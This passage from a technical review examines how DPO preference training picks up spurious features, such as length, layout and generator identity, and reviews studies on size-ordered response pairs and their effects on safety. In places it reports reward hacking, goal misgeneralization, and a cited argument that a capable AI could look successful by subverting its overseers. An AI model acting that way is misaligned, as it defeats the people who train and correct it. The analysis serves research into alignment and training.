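At the start w is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the average gradient over all pairs is −(β/2) m, where m is the mean feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. The first step is therefore proportional to m. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length rises on that step, regardless of why they were chosen.

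As the weights grow, pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for less. With the straight-line approximation, the average gradient becomes

−(β/2) m + (β²/4) M w

Here M is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal entries are the average squared differences in each feature, and its other entries, the cross-moments, are the average products of the differences in two features. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

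M w = (2/β) m

This equation has exactly one solution, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

### Mean bias and leakage

Two features are enough to show how the equation behaves. Let correctness be the causal feature and length the spurious one, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1. Let the cross-moment be 0.5, which means that the more correct response also tends to be longer, and let β be 1. If a is the learned weight on correctness and b the learned weight on length, the equilibrium is

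a + 0.5b = 2 × (mean difference in correctness)

0.5a + b = 2 × (mean difference in length)

Moya and colleagues split the spurious weight b into two parts. *Mean bias* is the part due to chosen responses having more of the spurious feature on average. *Leakage* is the part due to the spurious feature's correlation with the causal one, which lets some of what the model learns about correctness affect the weight on length. For three sets of mean differences, the results are:

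| Mean difference in correctness | Mean difference in length | Weight on correctness (a) | Part of b from mean bias | Part of b from leakage | Weight on length (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

When the mean differences are equal, the model ends up valuing length as much as correctness.

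If a developer balances the dataset so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, but the more correct response in a pair is usually longer, the model learns to prefer shorter answers. Choosing responses for correctness alone would make the chosen ones longer on average. Since they aren't, the best fit gives length a negative weight. Balancing a feature's average is therefore not enough to make it harmless while it remains correlated with quality, because a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself can still predict it in combination with correctness.

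### When the spurious weight vanishes

With a mean length difference of 0.03, mean bias and leakage cancel exactly, as they do when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about correctness.

Let D be the first response's features minus the second's, with the two responses in arbitrary order, and suppose the raters' true weight on correctness is 0.12. The first response then wins with probability σ(0.12 × D in correctness), or about 0.5 + 0.03 × (D in correctness). The chosen-minus-rejected difference is D if the first response wins and −D if it loses, so on average it is 0.06 × (D in correctness) × D. Across pairs, the square of D in correctness averages 1, and the product of D in correctness and D in length averages 0.5. The average chosen-minus-rejected difference is therefore 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 for correctness and 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 for length.

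The chosen responses are longer on average here, but their greater correctness accounts for all of the extra length, so the equilibrium weight on length is zero. This result doesn't require small margins if the labels follow Bradley–Terry on a weighted sum of the causal features. In that case, DPO in this setting is logistic regression with the correct formula, and with unlimited data it recovers the true weights, including those that are zero.

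The main theorem of Moya and colleagues seems to rule this out. Under the theorem, if the mean spurious difference or the cross-moment is nonzero, the model "generically" gives the spurious features nonzero weight. Both quantities are nonzero in the example, so whether the theorem rules it out depends on what "generically" means. The proof defines it as "outside a set of problem instances of measure zero". Moya and colleagues acknowledge the exact cancellation as the exception, and someone who picked the means and moments at random would have no chance of hitting it.

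But means and moments in a real dataset aren't independent random draws. Unbiased Bradley–Terry raters always produce the exceptional values. If the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution, the formula also gives zero for any rater whose choice depends only on a weighted sum of the causal features, even one who always picks the better response. So Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) make too strong a claim in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* when they summarize broadly that training gives weight to every feature that correlates with true value, even with infinite data and no wrong labels.

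Moya and colleagues say that the theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. That is correct, but the exception still holds, because raters who follow Bradley–Terry on causal features produce exactly the statistics for which the spurious weight vanishes.

They also simulated such a rater, using five causal and five spurious features, 10,000 pairs and 30 repetitions. The spurious weights rose above the predicted level, then drifted down but were still above it at the end. They attribute this to margins growing beyond the range in which the approximation holds. The formula suggests another possible explanation, which is that training ended before the weights had finished falling. In the example with the zero weight, the first step still raises the weight on length, because the mean length difference is positive. If training follows the approximate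 gradient in small steps, the weight on length climbs to about 0.023, when the weight on correctness is about 0.074, and then falls back towards zero. A run that stops early will keep some of the spurious weight, and developers often stop DPO after a single pass through the data.

Two companion simulations agreed better with the theory, though one did so only after a correction for large margins. Neither shows that a model would learn a spurious feature from an unbiased rater's choices, because one simulation had no rater and set the mean differences directly, and the simulated rater in the other used the spurious features.

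### Why a rule-made order need not cancel

Rearranging the two equations makes the condition for a zero weight easier to see:

b = (8/3) × ( mean difference in length − 0.5 × mean difference in correctness )

The second term in the brackets is the extra length that correctness accounts for. The model learns to favour length if the chosen responses are longer than correctness explains, and to avoid it if they are shorter. The two terms are equal with an unbiased rater, but there is no particular reason for them to be equal when a rule chooses between responses without using their text.

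Suppose a rule always marks the larger model's response as chosen. The average difference in length then reflects the two models' writing habits. If the larger model tends to write long introductions, it will do so whether its answer is much better, slightly better, or worse than the smaller model's. If this habit raises the mean length difference from 0.03 to 0.06 and leaves the other averages unchanged, the weight on length rises from zero to 0.08, the same as the weight on correctness. Any other habit that helps identify the larger model beyond what quality reveals will also get some weight, which may explain some of the extra signals in the two-generator data described earlier.

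Correct labels don't fully prevent this. Suppose the larger model's response is better in every pair, but by varying amounts, and its introductions are equally long regardless of the gap in quality. The small-margin formula still gives length a positive weight. When the better response is only slightly better, the difference in correctness produces only a small margin, so adding some weight for length lowers the loss. A judge that favours long answers also raises the mean length difference above what quality explains, but by changing the labels.

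### Shift error and estimation error

The equilibrium formula doesn't include the number of pairs. It contains only β and the averages m and M, which depend on the source of the pairs. More pairs from the same source give more precise estimates of these averages, so the model gets closer to the same weights, including any unwanted ones.

Moya and colleagues make this precise by asking how far a trained model falls short of the best possible weights for the setting where people will use it. They divide the shortfall into two parts:

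- **Estimation error** exists because the developer has only a finite sample of pairs. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.
- **Shift error** would remain with unlimited pairs, because the best weights for the training source aren't the best weights for the new setting.

In one simulation, training used between 200 and 50,000 pairs, and testing used pairs in which the spurious features had the opposite relation to quality. More data slightly raised accuracy on pairs like those in training, but accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below chance. This fits the theory, but the exception above makes it surprising. According to the published settings, the labels depended only on the causal features, so that much data should have brought the spurious weights close to zero. Something else must have kept them from shrinking, perhaps the simulation's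 limit on the size of the weights, or spurious features that carried information about the labels that the causal features did not.

A second test, with a small neural network, is easier to interpret. Moya and colleagues gave each item a hidden quality score that determined the labels, and fed the network a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. The network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. On the conflicting pairs, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

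The settings suggest a reason. The causal features were noisy readings of the hidden score, and one spurious feature appears to have been a much cleaner one. Any method that minimizes errors on such pairs will rely on the cleaner signal, so the cancellation can also fail without a biased rater. For example, a small language model may detect a confident tone more reliably than a wrong number of tablets. If confident answers are usually right in the training pairs, tone helps the model predict the labels, even when an expert has checked every one.

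### When the learned weight does harm

A spurious weight affects how well the model ranks responses only if the feature's relation to quality changes between training and use (a distribution shift). If the causal averages stay the same, the average margin changes by β × (spurious weight) × (change in the mean spurious difference).

In the example where both weights are 0.08, the average margin on the training pairs is 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.0096, and half of it comes from length. If better responses stop being longer on average, the margin falls to 0.0048, and differences in length add noise to individual comparisons. If better responses are instead shorter than worse ones by the same amount, the two halves cancel, and on average the model has no preference for the better response. Moya and colleagues give an example from safety training. If safe responses in the training pairs tend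 to hedge, the model may learn to favour hedging, and then rate an unsafe response as safe because it hedges even more.

If the statistics don't change, the spurious weight is harmless by this measure. But the measure assumes the model will only rank another set of pairs. A language model writes its own responses, so a weight on length can immediately lead to padding. Moya and colleagues point out that a small spurious weight in a reward model can also change which response a system picks if it always takes the highest-scoring one.

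### Goal misgeneralization and causal confusion

Moya and colleagues connect their result to *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

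Thornley and colleagues are most concerned about apparent success as a spurious feature. They argue that in most training situations, the best way to look successful is to be helpful, harmless and honest. A more capable system with more freedom may have other ways, such as subverting the people who oversee it. The formula supports one step of this argument, that a feature correlated with quality can acquire weight of its own. It doesn't establish that a language model represents apparent success as a feature, or that fine-tuning would give that feature enough weight to produce such behaviour.

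Before DPO existed, researchers had studied the underlying problem as *causal confusion*, in which a model comes to depend on something that merely accompanies the true cause. Much of that work concerned programs that learn by imitating an expert. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem in reward models trained on preferences between simulated robot movements. They computed the labels from a known true reward and trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one robot controller to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

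| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked the failing controllers above the successful ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the controllers' training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Its reward model took joint angles and speeds as inputs, although the true reward did not depend on them, and performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues removed them.

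High accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem, because those pairs came from the same source and contained the same correlations. A developer who sets aside a tenth of a preference dataset for testing has the same problem. Maximizing the learned reward also caused distribution shift, because it took the controllers into situations that the training pairs hardly covered.

In the feeding task, the reward model learned the wrong function of a relevant feature, the distance from spoon to mouth. Nearly all the example movements approached from the front, and the model learned to favour a lower signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Errors like this don't fit neatly into a division between causal and spurious features, because the feature itself matters.

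### How far this carries over to language models

The formula's assumption of linearity is its largest departure from practice. A language model computes its own features, and training can change those features as well as their weights. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this and add that training might instead change a model's beliefs or its persona. They still expect the linear approximation to be roughly right for light fine-tuning, because some evidence suggests that models often represent features linearly, and because reweighting existing features is plausibly the easiest way to lower the loss. Large margins are a lesser problem. When margins were large in the simulations, the formula underestimated the spurious weights, and correcting for the flattening of the logistic curve restored the fit in some cases.

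Moya and colleagues also acknowledge that the division of features is an idealization. They use it to explain how spurious learning happens, but say that their proposed remedy, adding pairs of equally good responses to the training data, doesn't depend on it. For a language model, the division can change from prompt to prompt because users sometimes want a longer response, so no single weight on length can suit every prompt.

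Their tests are all synthetic, including one in which a small language model chooses between invented hotels. They defend this by arguing that causal and spurious factors are entangled in real preference data, so nobody could measure reliance on each separately. That is a fair reason to begin with synthetic data, but the tests don't show how large the effect is in ordinary datasets. In their October 2026 follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues partly addressed this by inserting emojis into real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, but extending the work to natural preference data remains open.

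Independent evidence on language models is mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared DPO, supervised fine-tuning (which imitates example answers) and KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) on datasets with 10% and 90% spuriousness. The tasks, also synthetic, covered mathematical reasoning, instructions with constraints and questions about a supplied document. Higher spuriousness often, but not always, reduced performance. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks that required using a lot of context.

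These results are evidence against the rule that a stronger correlation in the data always produces a worse model. They also suggest that the problem isn't limited to training on pairs. They are a weaker test of the equilibrium formula, because it predicts the weight on a feature and they measure task performance. Performance can stay high because the model ignored the feature, or because relying on it rarely caused errors on the test questions.

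## Treating the larger model's answer as the better one

The ordering rule that requires the least work doesn't use the text of the responses. A developer sends each prompt to two models, one larger or otherwise stronger than the other, and always marks the stronger model's response as chosen, even when the weaker model's response is better.

Versions of the rule date from 2023, when Sungdong Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on responses ranked by the size of the model that wrote them and by the examples in its prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, mention another early case, Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, which ranks GPT-4's answers above LLaMA-13B's.

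*Self-play fine-tuning*, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in January 2024, applies the same idea to a person and a model. The chosen response is the human text from a fine-tuning dataset, and the rejected one is whatever the current model writes for the same prompt. After each round, the updated model writes new rejected responses. Once the model's text matches the human text, further training has no effect. The aim is imitation, so every difference between the human's and the model's writing is part of the target difference. A developer who pairs two models usually wants only the stronger one's advantage in quality, so its other habits are spurious.

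### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) explain why the rule could work in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve from pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way. The "delta" is that difference in quality. In the cases they have in mind, imitating the chosen responses doesn't help the model or makes it worse, but preference training on the pairs makes its responses better than the chosen ones.

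The first controlled experiment used an easily counted quality, the number of bold headings in a response. The model being trained was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

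Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it use fewer headings. Training it to prefer those responses over ones with two headings made it use far more than any response in the data, turning nearly every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but an accidental difference of one heading per pair could have had the same effect as the deliberate one here.

The second experiment used general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, so the training data contained nothing better than the 8B model's own responses. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO is in the predicted direction but small.

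### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a list of d weights, θ, and outputs yes for an input x when θ · x is at least zero. An unknown list of weights, θ*, determines the correct answers under the same rule. The inputs follow a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, so a model's accuracy is 1 − angle/180°, where the angle is the one between θ and θ*.

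Two teachers answer every input. Training raises the log-probability that the student gives to the stronger teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's answer, so inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

v = θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

where c is the stronger teacher and r the weaker. Let α_c, α_r and α₀ be the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with θ*. The part of v that points towards θ* has length α_c − α_r, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. The student begins to improve if

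(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × (overlap between the errors in v and the student's own errors) > 0

Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, respectively, so the first term is about 0.096. The second term is typically only around 0.013 at d = 2,000, because errors in random directions barely overlap when there are many weights. Above d = 2,000, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help the student.

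The proof shows that the student can improve, but not that it improves much. If the three models' errors are orthogonal to one another, stopping training at the best point raises the student from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training indefinitely lowers it to 57%, because its weights end up pointing along v. If the two teachers' errors instead point in the same direction, much of the error cancels, and training indefinitely would raise the student to 85%. Models from the same family probably share many errors, which may be why drawing both teachers from one family works well.

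Habits that the two teachers don't share stay in v, even if they are unrelated to quality. The proof draws the teachers' errors at random, so they seldom align with the student's, but in practice they might. If the student already pads its answers and the larger teacher pads more than the smaller one, the pairs reinforce the padding.

### An 8B model trained on 3B-over-1.5B pairs

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The standard data for its next stage, the Tülu 3 preference dataset, used responses from a pool of 22 models and GPT-4o as the judge. The judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated new responses with two small models, and labeled the larger model's response as the better one.

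| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | n/a | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. With the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 83.4, and on MATH from 31.2 to 42.6. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, from 12.2 to 36.1. Leaving that benchmark out doesn't change the conclusion, since the two datasets' averages then tie at 66.1.

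Model size was a fair substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs that ranked the 3B model's response above the 1.5B model's. Relabelling all of these pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. The responses were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ordering rule and suggests the wrong labels did little damage.

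A size-based label can agree with a judge and still be wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks these labels against known answers. The labels were correct for 84.5% to 89.1% of agent-task pairs but only about 66% of reasoning-task pairs. These figures cover only the 18% to 24% of pairs in which exactly one response matched the known answer. In most of the other pairs, both responses were wrong.

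Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5B and 72B. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's final performance rose with the gap between the two models' average scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Tülu got worse when trained on the two datasets that paired the 72B model's responses, as the preferred ones, with those of the 32B or the 14B model. During these runs, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

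A stronger generator can also fail to help for less predictable reasons. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training Qwen3-8B on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model of the same family lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. The paper suggests this happened because the two search models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than skill.

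### How Olmo 3 used the rule

The gap between models is much wider in the Olmo 3 pairs mentioned earlier, where the chosen answer comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers built 200,000 of these pairs for the reasoning models. They would normally have used a varied pool of generators and a judge, but few models had openly readable reasoning.

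A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. Training it to imitate the 32B model's responses lowered the average to 64.5, although the 32B model scored 83.2. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The gains were mostly in mathematics and code, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Part of the advantage remained after later reinforcement learning, with the 7B model reaching 74.1 with DPO first and 71.9 without it, each in a single run.

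For the chat models, the developers combined size-ordered pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first judged pairs did not help, probably because nearly all the generators were strong, so the two responses differed little in quality. They fixed this by always including responses from weaker models and using the worst response as the rejected one, which made the judged pairs more like the size-ordered ones.

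They also noticed that the larger model wrote longer responses. They kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens in the single- and multi-turn chat data. They applied no such limit to the reasoning data, because longer responses help there.

The two sides also differ in a less obvious way, because the developers removed chosen responses that mentioned other AI companies but left the rejected ones unfiltered. Such a mention therefore always predicts rejection. This is probably harmless here, since Olmo shouldn't identify itself as Qwen, but filtering only one side of the pairs always creates a feature that predicts which response was rejected.

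### Generator identity as a confound

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Giuseppe Curci and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well the two generators' tendencies predict the label.

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let p_c be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have it, and p_r the share of the rejected generator's. Now imagine a classifier that sees only this feature. It picks the response that has the feature, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. (If the feature is commoner among rejected responses, it picks the one without.) Its accuracy at finding the chosen response is

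accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has bullet points, and the classifier is right. In 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of pairs, either both responses have them or neither does, and the classifier is right half the time, which adds 19%. The total is 75%, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5.

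Curci and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the two models write independently, but it holds without that assumption. The accuracy is 1/2 plus half the difference between the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature and the share in which only the rejected response has it. That difference always equals p_c − p_r. It is also the mean difference that produced mean bias in the previous section, here for a feature with only two values.

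An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics, where the larger model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the smaller one 10%, and half are about code, where the figures are reversed. Overall, each model uses them in half its responses, so the formula gives 50%, no better than chance, even though it gives 90% within each subject. The model in training reads the prompt, so it can learn to favour bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in code.

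### What pooling generators can and can't fix

With a pool of generators, the pair of models changes from prompt to prompt, so the formula uses the average gap. If half the pairs have a gap of +0.5 and half have a gap of −0.3, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy is 55%. The first kind of pair alone would have allowed 75%, and the second kind alone 65%. The gap is zero if the method that orders the pairs responds only to quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool.

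That second condition often fails. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, a bigger pool has the same problem, as Curci and colleagues acknowledge. The models also have to be mixed within each subject. If one pair handles all the mathematics and another handles all the code, each subject still has the confounds of a single pair.

Having each generator supply both chosen and rejected answers matters more than the number of generators. If ten models always supply the chosen answer and ten others always supply the rejected one, a trained model that can recognise their styles can still predict every label, though it has more styles to learn.

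### What happened in training

Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of two models from the same family, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. They did this for five pairs of models. The last column below shows the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score over four benchmarks.

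| Data | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | Median extra characters | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool with judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

The five pairs averaged −0.14 points, compared with +4.80 for the original data. Length doesn't explain this, because the two OLMo pairs barely differed in length and still did worse than the two Qwen pairs, which differed a lot. The loss also divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, which reduces the advantage of long text.

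Curci and colleagues therefore looked at layout. They recorded 11 features of responses to GSM8K problems, including boxed answers, hash marks before the answer, bold text and numbered lists, but not length. They then trained a logistic regression to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only these features. They report an AUROC (the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one) of 83% for an OLMo pair with little difference in length, and 100% for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be. Both results are for mathematics only, where models mark answers in especially regular ways.

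They also compared *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward margin favours the chosen response. It was about 27% higher with two generators than with the judged pool, although the benchmark scores were lower. They read this as *reward hacking*, meaning that the model got better at the training objective without getting better at the tasks. But the higher accuracy could also come from a larger difference in quality between the paired responses. They treat this difference as equal in the two kinds of data, but don't report measuring it. A 32B model is much better than a 0.6B model, and a large difference in quality should make pairs easier to rank even without any confound.

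Their last experiment tested pooling without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, drew the two responses in each pair from different tiers, and always labeled the higher-tier response as chosen. The figures are changes in the average score over seven benchmarks.

| Model in training | Average of the single pairs | Nine generators, no judge | Original pool with judge |
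|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Pooling helped three of the four models but closed less than half of the gap with the judged data. The gains came mainly from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points there but lost about 3 points each on GSM8K and MBPP, a coding benchmark.

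The design may have limited the benefit. The three top-tier models always wrote the chosen response and the three bottom-tier models always wrote the rejected one, so only the middle three appeared on both sides. A model that learned to recognise the tiers could still have predicted every label. The test also changed which generators took part, not just how many, so some of the improvement may come from better-suited models.

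### Why the results conflict

The two studies' results differ most clearly for the OLMo 2 family. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, which raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with its own judged preference data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version on answers from five other model pairs and saw almost no improvement, while its judged data worked well.

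The trained models differed in size, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Curci and colleagues' first test, Qwen3 4B-over-0.6B pairs did worse than the judged pool on all six trained models, which ranged from 1.5B to 8B. The choice of generators may matter more, because none of the five generator pairs Curci and colleagues tested was the one that had worked best for Geng and colleagues. Gemma 2 27B over 9B succeeded where other pairs failed, giving Mistral-7B-Instruct a gain of 0.80 points, compared with 0.52 from the judged pool.

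The two studies also differed in how they handled responses that hit the length limit. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777). They attribute this to small models sometimes repeating themselves until they reach the limit. Curci and colleagues discarded every response that hit the limit. This avoided one bias, but it probably also removed some of the small models' worst failures, which would have reduced the quality difference that the pairs were meant to teach.

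Training length could matter too. In the classifier proof, the student improves at first and can then get worse as it absorbs the teachers' errors. The Olmo 3 developers found that stopping early was important and tuned the amount of data. Curci and colleagues gave every run 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, though they tried lower learning rates for the two-generator data after finding that higher rates often damaged the model. They take this sensitivity as further evidence of a confound, but one would also expect it if the runs were too long for this kind of data.

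The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody in this dispute changed the style of the responses while keeping everything else fixed. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this, and considered such a test impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and can't be listed in advance. Their classifiers could identify the generator from style, and their training runs show that two-generator data often did badly, but the link between the two findings is an inference. Geng and colleagues don't fill the gap either, since they changed the labels on fixed responses but never compared two-generator pairs with a pool under the same ordering rule.

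### Wider gaps and weaker rejected responses

Two studies from 2026 found that making the two generators more different improved training on reasoning and code. If generator identity were always the dominant signal, this should have made training worse.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, on mathematics problems. They kept a 3B model as the source of rejected responses and used progressively stronger models, from 7B to 49B, to generate the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and code scores rose steadily. A judge also rated whether each reasoning step followed from the last, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. But some of the stronger generators belonged to the trained model's own family, so familiarity may have helped as well as strength.

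The gap between generators is different from the gap within a single pair, which varies widely even when the generators stay the same. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in the judge's ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters. One 4B model wrote both responses, so the source of a response could not predict its label, and they tried all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The untrained model scored about 71.1 in mathematics, and every combination raised that to between 71.9 and 73.0, even the one in which a wrong answer was preferred to a right one. They conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But if good reasoning usually leads to right answers, pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one should have favoured bad reasoning and lowered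 the score. The gain from those pairs suggests that part of the improvement comes from this kind of training in general, regardless of which response is preferred.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues varied the rejected responses instead in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026). GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. Every chosen response had passed a check and every rejected response had failed one, so the chosen response was the better one in every pair, at least in its result. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B and compared rejected responses from the model itself with those from smaller models. On code, all 18 combinations with a smaller model did better than training on the model's own rejected responses. For the 14B model, replacing its own failures step by step with those of a 1B Llama model raised accuracy from 59.73% to 63.28%.

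In the control experiments, replacing the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length mostly did little better than further imitation of the chosen responses. Real failures attached to the wrong prompts beat gibberish for every model, by up to 1.28 points. Real failures with their code tokens shuffled into nonsense also beat it, by up to 0.73 points. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the particular mistake in the rejected response. Among failures from the same generator, choosing those to which the trained model assigned lower probability also helped.

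These results are evidence against the idea that models always learn poorly from pairs that are easy to tell apart. They are weaker evidence that models learn nothing unwanted from such pairs. Cai and colleagues measured only whether programs passed their tests and whether final answers were right, so a model could have picked up all of GPT-4o's layout habits without scoring lower.

### When mixing generators harms safety

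The clearest evidence of harm comes from safety training. Wang and colleagues trained six 7B or 8B models on 10,000 safety prompts and compared several sources of preference pairs. They sent each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and measured the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the worst rating.

The safest models were trained on pairs of their own responses, with a reward model picking the best and worst. Next came models trained on pairs that a reward model picked from the responses of 6 or 11 models. The worst results came from fixed pairings, in which the model's own response was always rejected in favor of one from GPT-4o, a larger model or the original dataset's human-preferred responses.

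The training curves are consistent with a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were always chosen, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. When the model had written both responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. Across all the datasets, the safest models were trained on pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate may have contained too little information about safety to learn from.

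Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the likely shortcuts from one of the fixed pairings, which had an attack success rate of 51%. Equalising average length brought the rate to 49%, keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt brought it to 53%, and stripping out stray formatting marks raised it to 60%. So either the model relied on some other difference between the sources, or the problem wasn't a shortcut of this kind.

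A stronger model's response isn't always safer. Geng and colleagues found that training on their best dataset, which preferred Qwen 2.5 3B responses over 1.5B ones, lowered Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 90.1 to 74.7. The judged Tülu 3 data lowered it only to 79.1. The 3B model was itself less resistant than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so preferring the larger model's responses ranked the two models in the wrong order on this measure. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, where the larger model was more resistant, left Tülu almost unchanged at 89.2.

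The harm from mixing generators is consistent with the benefit that Curci and colleagues found in pooling them. Both they and Wang and colleagues found that a pool did better than one fixed pair of models. Wang and colleagues' safety study also found that a single generator on both sides did better still, an option that Curci and colleagues didn't test.

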